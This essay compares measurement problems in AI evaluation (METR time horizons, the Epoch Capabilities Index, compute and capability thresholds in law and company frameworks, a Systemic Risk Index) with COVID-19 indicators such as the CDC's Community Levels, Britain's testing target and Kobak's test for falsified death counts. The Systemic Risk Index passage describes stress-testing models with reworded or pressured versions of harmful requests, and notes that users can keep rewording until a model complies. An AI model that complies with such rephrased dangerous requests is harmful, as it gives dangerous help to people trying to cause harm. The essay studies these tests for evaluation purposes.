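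The time horizon can in principle avoid saturation, because METR can add longer tasks and keep measuring in hours. But adding a 20-hour task requires someone to design it and skilled people to spend 20 hours each doing it. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228.

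The new suite was nearly saturated within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

When a system nears the limit of what a test can measure, the analyst's choices start to matter as much as the system's performance. In March, METR (2026) tested reasonable alternatives to its own method in a research note. A correction earlier that month had already lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

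| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of the most capable models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; usually 5–10% either way for other models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
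| Treating all tasks over eight hours as eight-hour tasks | 10–15% lower |

Most of these changes lower the estimate, but it generally stays within the confidence interval. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because this removed its strong results on a handful of research engineering tasks.

When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve could be steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. A headline indicator that drops when performance improves needs to be replaced, or at least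 calculated with a different curve.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In October, as Nguyen and Fithian noted, that model was still the last point on the chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

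The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

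Training may explain much of the weaker results. Developers can improve a model by rewarding it automatically whenever its code runs or its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They can't easily do so when success takes months to establish or when experts disagree about it. The original tasks all had automatic scoring, so a longer version of the same suite would not have revealed this weakness. Adding a new kind of task makes the series harder to continue, but it was worthwhile in this case.

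### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

The pandemic figures suggested that trends stay reliable despite errors that make the levels unreliable, provided the errors stay constant. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, tested whether this also holds for METR's chart. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. METR estimates that the time for one in five individual attempts is off by more than a factor of about three.

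The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out of the growth rate, just as a constant detection rate does. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in every horizon shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. That is tolerable for a forecast, but a factor of 2.3 would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether today's model can finish a task that takes a person a full working day.

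An error in task times that grows with task length distorts the measured doubling time. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, who finished in four hours what a typical engineer would do in eight, while the times for one-hour tasks were accurate. An AI system that progressed from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks would appear to have reached only four-hour tasks. The chart would show two doublings instead of three, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would appear to be 5.4 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

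Nguyen and Fithian examined a related assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems and compared it with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also fitted a curve that allowed for this, and on all 12 of their measures it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a version of METR's curve did.

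Nguyen and Fithian's other result largely supports the trend despite this problem. They calculated each system's ability on an abstract scale, without converting it into hours. After they stretched and shifted that scale to fit, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to record the growth of AI ability well, though the hours on its axis are wrong in places. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than a day could have flat or steep stretches of their own, so a future leap or stall on the chart might come from the tasks rather than the AI systems.

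The measured trend also depends on the years it covers. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or about threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written about Time Horizon 1.1, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which other accounts of the same data round to four months. The change from seven months to 3.6 is far bigger than any ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times.

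Most of the apparent acceleration is probably real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures sped up around the 2024 appearance of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cautions that tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have seen the same speed-up, which fits METR's later findings on judgment.

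Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. In late 2025, the best measured horizon was about five hours. Thirteen months of growth would take it to 18 hours at the old rate and to 61 at the new one. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

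Even perfect measurements of past progress aren't enough to predict future progress. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's trend is good evidence of how fast AI has improved on the kind of task METR tests, but much weaker evidence of what will happen next year.

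### Joining new tests to old ones

A new test suite has no past results, so researchers have to connect it to the old one. METR did this for Time Horizon 1.1 by retesting old models. At release, it had new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most fell within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Retesting serves the same purpose as running two case definitions side by side during an epidemic, but researchers can do it later if the old models are still stored.

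But the check was fairly weak. The intervals are so wide that quite different values would have passed. Some old models were no longer available, and others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. The new suite therefore can't confirm the early part of the curve. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to evaluators.

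Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind it because most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. The method uses item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model from all the scores together. The benchmarks can be compared because some models have taken several of them.

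In a simplified example, model A has taken only the old test, model C only the new one, and model B both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1.5% (inferred) |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| Model C | 98.5% (inferred) | 80% |

Model B's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 4 on the new one, so the new test cuts the odds by a factor of 16. Applying the same factor to the other models gives their missing scores. B is then as far ahead of A as C is ahead of B, with 16 times the odds of success in each case. On the old test alone, B would appear to lead A by 60 points and C to lead B by only 18, because the test is nearly saturated for C.

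This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability and that a test is equally hard for every model of the same ability. If the old test covers general knowledge, the new one covers coding, and B's developer has concentrated on coding, B might score 50% on the new test instead of 20%. The method would then underestimate the new test's difficulty, and C's lead over B would shrink from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4, even though C's score hadn't changed. With many models and many tests, one specialized model distorts the results less. But if the whole industry concentrates on coding and mathematics, every link between the tests shifts in the same direction, and the index will partly reflect what developers chose to work on.

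The index also has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many tests, since a time horizon at least has a meaning in hours. Some forecasters have tried to get both the breadth of the index and a meaningful unit by converting index scores into METR horizons, as the CDC converted admissions into positivity.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real research and the 80% horizon is the less reliable of METR's two figures. METR's own measurements are also unreliable above 16 hours, so the conversion has little reliable data to draw on for the newest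 models.

Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is more troubling than a constant gap, which would leave the trend intact. Four months at one company is a short record, and engineers hand over harder work as their systems improve, which would make the internal figure grow too slowly. But if the difference persists on a fixed set of real tasks, METR's doubling time will greatly overstate how quickly AI is learning to do research, even if it accurately describes progress on METR's own tests.

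## Thresholds and combined risk levels

Most people who look up their county on a dashboard can't tell whether 250 weekly cases per 100,000 people is a reason to wear a mask. Health agencies therefore set thresholds, sorted places into levels such as low, medium and high, and attached advice to each level. Germany's hospitalisation thresholds worked this way. A level is easy to act on, but it doesn't show how close a place is to the next threshold or whether its numbers are rising. If the level combines several indicators, it also doesn't show which one determined it. Moving a threshold also changes who gets a warning, even if the disease and the data stay the same.

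### Two rules for the same county

On 25 February 2022 the CDC changed the rule behind its advice on masks. Since September 2020 it had given each county a transmission level based on new cases and test positivity, using the higher level when the two indicators gave different levels. *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies* (Christie, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) lists the thresholds.

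| Old rule: transmission level | Low | Moderate | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100,000 people in 7 days | Under 10 | 10–49.99 | 50–99.99 | 100 or more |
| Positive tests in 7 days | Under 5% | 5–7.99% | 8–9.99% | 10% or more |

The new rule, in the CDC's *COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022), relies mainly on hospital data. Case counts only determine which hospital thresholds apply. Again, the higher of the two hospital results sets the level.

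| New rule: Community Level | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 cases: admissions per 100,000 in 7 days | Under 10 | 10–19.9 | 20 or more |
| Under 200 cases: beds with COVID-19 patients | Under 10% | 10–14.9% | 15% or more |
| 200 cases or more: admissions per 100,000 in 7 days | Not possible | Under 10 | 10 or more |
| 200 cases or more: beds with COVID-19 patients | Not possible | Under 10% | 10% or more |

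Suppose a county had 250 weekly cases per 100,000 people, 8 admissions per 100,000 and COVID-19 patients in 6% of its hospital beds. Under the old rule, its transmission level would have been high, whatever its positivity, because it had more than 100 cases. The CDC would have advised everyone there to wear a mask in indoor public places. Under the new rule, its level would have been medium, because it had more than 200 cases but both hospital figures were below 10. The CDC would have advised only people at high risk to ask their doctor about wearing a mask, and people in contact with them to consider wearing one. With 190 cases and the same hospital figures, its level would have been low.

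The CDC's *U.S. COVID-19 Community Levels by County Map* (2022) listed both Calhoun and Bullock counties in Alabama as medium on 3 March, which hid large differences between them. Calhoun had 293 cases and 2.9 admissions per 100,000, while Bullock had 20 cases and 11.9 admissions. Someone trying to avoid infection would have wanted to know that Calhoun's reported case rate was nearly 15 times Bullock's, while a hospital manager would have cared more that Bullock's admission rate was four times Calhoun's.

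The thresholds could also give a county a higher risk level than one with almost twice as many hospital admissions. A county with 199 cases and 19.9 admissions was rated medium, but one with 200 cases and 10 admissions was rated high.

### Fewer counties at the high level

According to the CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022), more than 97% of US counties had substantial or high transmission just before the rule changed. The CDC had advised universal masking at both levels. Under the new rule, it advised universal masking only at the high level, which covered 37.3% of counties and 28.2% of the population on 24 February. The epidemic was shrinking at the time, but most of the difference came from the new rule.

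The CDC also applied both rules to five earlier dates.

| Date | Substantial or high transmission (old rule) | High transmission only (old rule) | High Community Level (new rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2021 | 68.8% | 40.5% | 10.6% |
| 30 July 2021, as Delta spread | 79.5% | 61.3% | 30.1% |
| 3 September 2021, Delta's peak | 99.0% | 97.0% | 79.6% |
| 5 November 2021 | 88.0% | 71.2% | 40.1% |
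| 15 January 2022, Omicron's peak | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.5% |

One argument for the change is that nearly every county had the same colour on the old map, so it couldn't help anyone decide where to send nurses. A benchmark that every new AI system passes has a similar problem. The CDC's main argument, however, was that vaccines and earlier infections had made a case less likely to be severe than in 2020, and case counts didn't separate mild illness from severe. The agency now wanted to prevent severe disease and keep hospitals from becoming overwhelmed, so it chose indicators of those two things.

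The CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) gives practical reasons for excluding other indicators. Home tests had made test positivity less useful. Deaths came too late and were too few in small counties, and only 71% of emergency departments supplied data. The CDC rejected percentage changes because the public would find them hard to interpret, so the Community Level did not directly measure whether an outbreak was growing.

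The public's patience also mattered. When the CDC (2022) announced the new levels, its director, Rochelle Walensky, said it wanted to "give people a break from things like mask wearing" when levels were low. A reporter from San Jose objected that the new levels didn't show his readers how to avoid catching and spreading the virus, which was mainly what they wanted to know. Walensky replied that anyone could still wear a mask and look up the amount of disease in their area. Another reporter asked whether the levels took account of people with long COVID who had never been in hospital, which they didn't.

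The *People's External Review of the CDC* (2023), by the campaign group People's CDC, accused the agency of creating maps that played down the risk of transmission. It argued that the agency's messages left most people unaware when transmission was high, and that those who did know were more likely to wear masks. The review was based partly on a survey of nearly 500 health workers, researchers and community leaders, who don't represent the public. But the CDC's own figures support the complaint that the new level warned people later. As Delta spread, it would have put 30% of counties at high on 30 July 2021 and 80% five weeks later. Roughly half of all counties would therefore have reached high during those five weeks, after the old rule had already warned most people in them.

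The CDC still published transmission levels and told hospitals and nursing homes to keep using them, but those levels no longer determined the headline advice. A resident's chance of catching the virus and a hospital's chance of running out of beds are different risks, and the CDC would have served people better by showing both with equal prominence.

### How well the levels predicted severe illness

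The CDC tested whether each rule could predict hospital strain and deaths three weeks later. Its measure was roughly how often, for two counties at different levels, the one at the higher level went on to have the worse outcome. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Outcome three weeks later | Transmission levels | Community Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, inpatient beds and intensive care beds | 65–69% | 71–80% |
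| Deaths | 60–61% | 63–65% |

The new levels were better on every outcome, but the larger improvement is less impressive than it looks because the Community Levels include admissions and occupied beds, and a county with many COVID-19 patients today will often have many in three weeks. Deaths were a harder test because they weren't part of either rule, and the improvement was only a few percentage points. The CDC also chose its thresholds using the same data, from March 2021 to January 2022, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

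Those figures come from early versions of the Community Levels with four categories. After experts urged the CDC to simplify them to three, it compared six sets of thresholds by how well they separated counties at the high level from the rest. All six had average scores between 79% and 81%, so predictive accuracy gave little reason to prefer one set, even though a stricter or looser set could change the advice for millions of people.

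A "high" rating also didn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* (Yaesoubi, You and colleagues, 2023) points out that the CDC's rule wasn't explicitly tied to the event it was supposed to warn of, local hospitals exceeding their capacity. The paper develops rules that are tied to that event, using simulated epidemics in which new variants could be milder or more severe than earlier ones. It relies on simulations rather than historical data alone because the relationships in past data might not last.

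### False alarms and missed warnings

Any threshold will produce some false alarms and miss some real dangers, and lowering it trades missed dangers for false alarms. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, propose that officials state how they weigh the two errors. Let *p* be the chance that a place will have high mortality in three weeks, and let *w* be the cost of a missed warning divided by the cost of a false alarm. Issuing a warning has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because that is the chance that it proves unnecessary. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *w*. Officials should therefore issue a warning when:

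**p > 1 ÷ (1 + w)**

If a missed warning and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for issuing a warning is a 50% chance of high mortality. If a missed warning is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33%, and if a false alarm is twice as bad, it rises to 67%. Two governments could agree that a state has a 40% chance of high mortality and still disagree about whether to warn people, because they weigh the errors differently. The public couldn't tell from the CDC's colours which error the agency considered worse.

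Bilinski and colleagues also found that fixed thresholds go out of date. In the third quarter of 2022, cases, admissions and bed occupancy all rose, but mortality stayed lower than in earlier waves. Their alternative method estimates how strongly admissions now predict deaths, based on recent weeks for which the later deaths are already known, and adjusts the threshold accordingly. It predicted deaths and intensive care use better than fixed thresholds did, and admissions alone worked about as well as all three of the CDC's indicators.

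A threshold that changes every week could make people suspect that officials are adjusting it to get the result they want. Bilinski and colleagues propose addressing concerns about "moving the goalposts" by making the process transparent. Their method also needs a steady supply of data on outcomes. AI developers and legislators have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they have to set their thresholds by judgement.

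### Training-compute thresholds

The simplest AI thresholds in law are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely through society, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold.

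The United States has used a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 now uses the same number and includes the computation for later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company's model can cross the compute threshold without triggering them.

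Better algorithms weaken these thresholds because they let developers get the same capability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. If a model takes 10^25 operations to train today, an equally capable model would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, an eighth of the European threshold. The newer model could do the same dangerous things, but the law would not presume that it poses systemic risk.

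Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. They bring more models above the threshold, including some far behind the best. A legislator would have to raise the threshold over time to cover only the leading models, or lower it to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability.

A threshold on training operations also leaves out the computation used to run the model. Suppose a model just below the threshold solves a difficult hacking task in 10% of attempts. If a user runs it 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The user has to recognise the successful attempt, but this is often easy in hacking because the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

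A training-compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers must do further tests. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested, and that number is much harder to dispute than a claim about danger. The EU AI Act mostly uses the threshold this way, requiring evaluations of models that cross it rather than banning them. A model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

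### Capability thresholds and their revision

AI companies' own safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, the company is supposed to have certain safeguards in place or stop. These thresholds are closer to the danger than a count of computing operations, but their wording is much less exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all 12 companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them.

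Google DeepMind's framework became less precise in 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 set the threshold for models that speed up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. Leading companies were already using AI in their own research by the time version 3.0 appeared. The company also merged two cyberattack thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one that has none.

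The dates missing from version 3.0 matter as much as the missing number. Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, then by 14 and 18 points in the next two years. If it rises by 22 points the year after that, progress is 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024, which exceeds the doubling threshold in version 2.0, but only 1.4 times as fast as the average of the previous two years. Under version 3.0, a company could choose either comparison, and if it always compared progress with recent years, a gradual acceleration might never look substantial.

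DeepMind may have had good reasons. The doubling was only an example, and there is no agreed way to measure the speed of research, so the old threshold was less exact than it looked. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had learned that its threshold was badly chosen or wanted more freedom as its models approached the threshold. The CDC's change was also controversial, but the agency published both sets of thresholds, its tests, and maps of the same dates under each rule, so people could criticise the change in detail.

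Version 3.0 also lets DeepMind consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. This makes some sense, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if companies take turns releasing models that are each 10% riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though every company can say it added only a little.

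An organisation can also keep a threshold and change what happens when it is crossed. In March 2022 the CDC advised people at high risk in medium-level counties to ask their doctor whether they needed a mask. By August it was telling them to wear one, although the thresholds for medium were the same. Anthropic weakened its response in version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by removing its commitment to pause unilaterally. Unlike DeepMind, it published a long explanation, so people can assess its reasoning and may reasonably reject it. Its main argument was that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on.

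Vague thresholds could also weaken the law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to act at "2x" is easier to enforce than a promise to act when progress is "substantial".

### The Systemic Risk Index

Some AI dashboards combine many test results into one grade. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which covers 18 models and draws 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The index sorts the items into four types of risk from the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

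The researchers first give a model each item in its original form, but they don't count this result because the model may have seen the public benchmark during training. They then give the model several altered versions of the item. Four change the wording, tone or framing of the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Another places the request in a realistic work scenario with invented documents and some pressure to finish the task.

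Dashboard users can combine the results as an average or a worst-case score. The average counts all the altered versions, while the worst-case score averages only the model's lowest result on each item. Switching from the average to the worst case lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | −16.7 |
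| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | −14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | −36.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | −23.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | −28.6 |

On average, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.7 Flash look equally safe. In the worst case they are more than 13 points apart, because Llama is more likely to give a dangerous answer to at least one version of a request. The worst-case gap matters if users are trying to cause harm, since they can keep rewording a request until the model complies. The average is more informative about ordinary users, who ask once and aren't trying to get around a refusal.

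The worst-case score doesn't show whether a model failed once or every time. It also falls as researchers try more versions. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time and its failures are random. Its average is 90, but the chance of five safe answers in a row is only 59%, so its worst-case score with five versions is 59. With ten versions, the same model would score 35. Worst-case scores from different dashboards are therefore comparable only if the dashboards test the same number of versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an average of about 90 and a worst-case score of 73, well above the 59 expected from random failures, which suggests that its failures are concentrated on particular requests.

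Even the worst-case score is an average across items, so a model that fails completely on one item loses less than a tenth of a point, whether the item concerns a mildly misleading message or a nerve agent. Scoring each model by its single worst answer would avoid this, but almost every model would probably get zero, so readers couldn't use the index to compare models.

The index also averages across the four types of risk. In the version of the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues show, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai have almost the same overall score, 59.6 and 59.3. But xAI scores 71.2 on cyberattacks and 41.4 on manipulation, while Z.ai scores 61.1 and 48.1. The CDC's rule took the more worrying of two hospital indicators, so empty beds couldn't cancel out a surge in admissions. Under that rule, Z.ai would rank clearly ahead of xAI because its lowest score is higher.

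Users can also decide how much a model's general capability counts against it. The dashboard combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c* as follows:

**score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w**

The combined score depends only on the model's behaviour when *w* is 0 and only on its capability when *w* is 1. Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, while a weak one scores 50 and 20. The strong model looks safer at *w* = 0, by 85 to 50. The weak one looks safer at *w* = 0.5, by 63 to 58, because it can do less damage when it complies. Neither ranking is wrong, so if a dashboard shows only one, its designers have decided for readers how much capability should count.

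Some of the differences between scores may arise because the alterations changed what the items test. A human reviewer compared altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. A low worst-case score on manipulation may therefore sometimes reflect a changed question.

Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

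## Targets and gaming

An indicator can work well until people's jobs or reputations depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law is better known as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a popular AI ranking, quotes both versions. Goodhart's own wording is more careful, because a target can distort a number without making it useless.

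People under pressure to improve a number can change how they count, so that the same events produce a better figure. They can also change their behaviour or falsify the data. Targets are often meant to change behaviour, since a government that promises more tests is supposed to do more testing. Changing behaviour becomes gaming when the number improves without a corresponding change in what it is meant to measure.

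### Britain's 100,000 tests a day

On 2 April 2020 the UK government set a target of 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day by the end of the month. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, later announced that the country had carried out 122,000 tests on 30 April. HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, reported that about 40,000 of these were kits the government had posted to people, and that it could not tell whether anyone had used them. Without the kits, the total was about 82,000. HSJ reported that the government had changed its counting method to hit the target, and had consistently missed the target in the days that followed.

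The government also widened access to tests just before the deadline. In a letter under The BMJ's *Leading statistician slams UK's reporting of swab tests as "travesty of science"*, a reader points out that from 29 April any front-line worker in England, including journalists and food distribution workers, could get a test without symptoms. The reader could find no plan that explained why. Testing healthy workers can be sensible, but it also makes a daily target easier to reach.

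Norgrove (2020), chair of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, wrote to Hancock on 11 May to ask what the target was supposed to count, and listed four possibilities. Each of these counts can rise without the country finding more infections.

| Meaning of "tests" | One way to raise the number without finding more infections |
|---|---|
| Testing capacity | Laboratories install machines that stand idle |
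| Tests administered | Staff test the same people more often |
| Test results received | Laboratories clear a backlog |
| Number of people tested | Test sites look for healthy volunteers |

An unused kit in the post doesn't fit any of the four meanings.

The government had by then announced a new ambition of 200,000 tests a day by the end of May. In his reply of 27 May, Hancock (2020) defined this as capacity, which officials would measure by asking laboratories each day how many tests they could provide. That definition was clear, but the government could meet its target without testing anyone.

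In a much sharper second letter, on 2 June, Norgrove wrote that the aim seemed to be to show the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding. He objected that the headline total still added kits posted out to tests carried out. Hancock answered that his department had built the programme "at great speed" to meet an urgent need and that its data systems were still developing. He promised a weekly report on how many people the testing and tracing service reached and how quickly, and separate estimates of how many people were infected. This was an improvement, because the daily test total had been a poor guide to both.

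### Whether the target expanded testing

Defenders of the target can argue that it made the government build laboratories quickly, and that this mattered more than a tidy definition. Capacity rose from 2,100 tests a day on 8 March to 10,949 on 27 March, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Even without the posted kits, the total for 30 April was more than seven times the 27 March capacity. The National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* also found that the health department had rapidly increased capacity from April, from a low base.

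It is much harder to say how much of this growth the target caused, because capacity had already increased fivefold in the 19 days before 27 March. If capacity had kept growing by the same number of tests each day, it would have reached only about 27,000 by 30 April, but with the same percentage growth each day it would have reached about 210,000. The target probably helped, since a public deadline gives officials a reason to remove obstacles.

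By the end of May, the UK was close to carrying out as many daily tests as ministers had claimed a month earlier. *Impact of false-positives and false-negatives in the UK's COVID-19 RT-PCR testing programme* (2020) gives an official figure of 100,664 tests on 31 May, of which 1.6% were positive. This figure may also be too high if it includes posted kits.

The government met a later target, capacity for 500,000 tests a day by the end of October 2020, but auditors found that only 68% of that capacity was in use, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. The share of results that arrived within 24 hours had dropped from 93% in June to 14% in mid-October, and a slow result is of little use to someone deciding whether to stay at home. The target didn't necessarily cause the delays, because the service had also failed to plan for the surge in demand when schools and universities reopened.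 But anyone following only the capacity figure would have thought that testing was going well.

Posted kits also became a much larger part of the programme. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) reports that the service had distributed 691 million rapid tests by 26 May 2021 and had results for 96 million of them, or 14%. If the government had counted these kits as it did on 30 April 2020, its total would have been about seven times the number of recorded results.

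### Counts that vary too little

The UK's total was misleading, but journalists could show why because the government had published its components. Invented numbers are harder to expose from outside. One method is to check whether daily counts are too smooth, since real counts vary by chance and people who make up figures often forget this.

*Underdispersion* (Kobak, 2022) uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when many people each have a small, independent chance of experiencing one. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. If 800 people die on an average day, the typical deviation is the square root of 800, or about 28, so roughly a third of days should have fewer than 772 deaths or more than 828. Real epidemic counts usually vary more than this, because people infect each other in clusters and offices report less at weekends,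 so variation well below the Poisson level is suspicious.

In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported daily COVID-19 deaths of 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793. The variance was 10.6, but chance alone should have produced a variance of about 795. Kobak simulated a million weeks with the same average, and only seven varied as little as Russia's. In the same week, daily deaths in the United States ranged from 1,185 to 2,010.

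Poor detection does not look like falsification under this check. If a country misses nine out of ten deaths at random, its recorded death counts will still vary at least as much as the Poisson distribution predicts.

Kobak applied the test to 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. He flagged a country if its counts were significantly too smooth in at least 15 weeks or in four weeks in a row, which should almost never happen by chance. He flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. Within Russia, 82 of 85 regions failed the test, while none of the 60 US health jurisdictions did. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death every week since the beginning of 2021.

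The anomaly may have an innocent explanation. A country whose laboratories are working at full capacity may report the same number of cases every day. Kobak considers this unlikely for most of the countries he flagged, because the anomaly was mainly in deaths, which were far less numerous than cases, and often appeared when the figures were lower than before. Roukema (2021) suggests in *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* that an office might process a fixed number of files each day. An office might also spread a backlog evenly over the week. Both practices would make the data worse, but officials might adopt either without trying to hide anything.

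Moving deaths from one day to another within a week doesn't change the weekly total, so it can't explain weekly totals that vary too little. Only Belarus and Nicaragua had too little variation in their weekly totals as well as their daily figures. In the other countries, an office may have evened out the daily figures, although a rising or falling epidemic could also have hidden any smoothing of the weekly totals.

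Excess mortality strengthens the case for deliberate tampering. The eight countries where excess deaths exceeded reported COVID-19 deaths by the largest factor had all failed Kobak's test. Too little testing or poor record-keeping could explain such a gap, but wouldn't make the daily counts so smooth. Kobak concludes that tampering is the most likely explanation overall. This is convincing for Russia and Nicaragua, but much less so for Mongolia, which failed the test even though it had fewer excess deaths than reported COVID-19 deaths.

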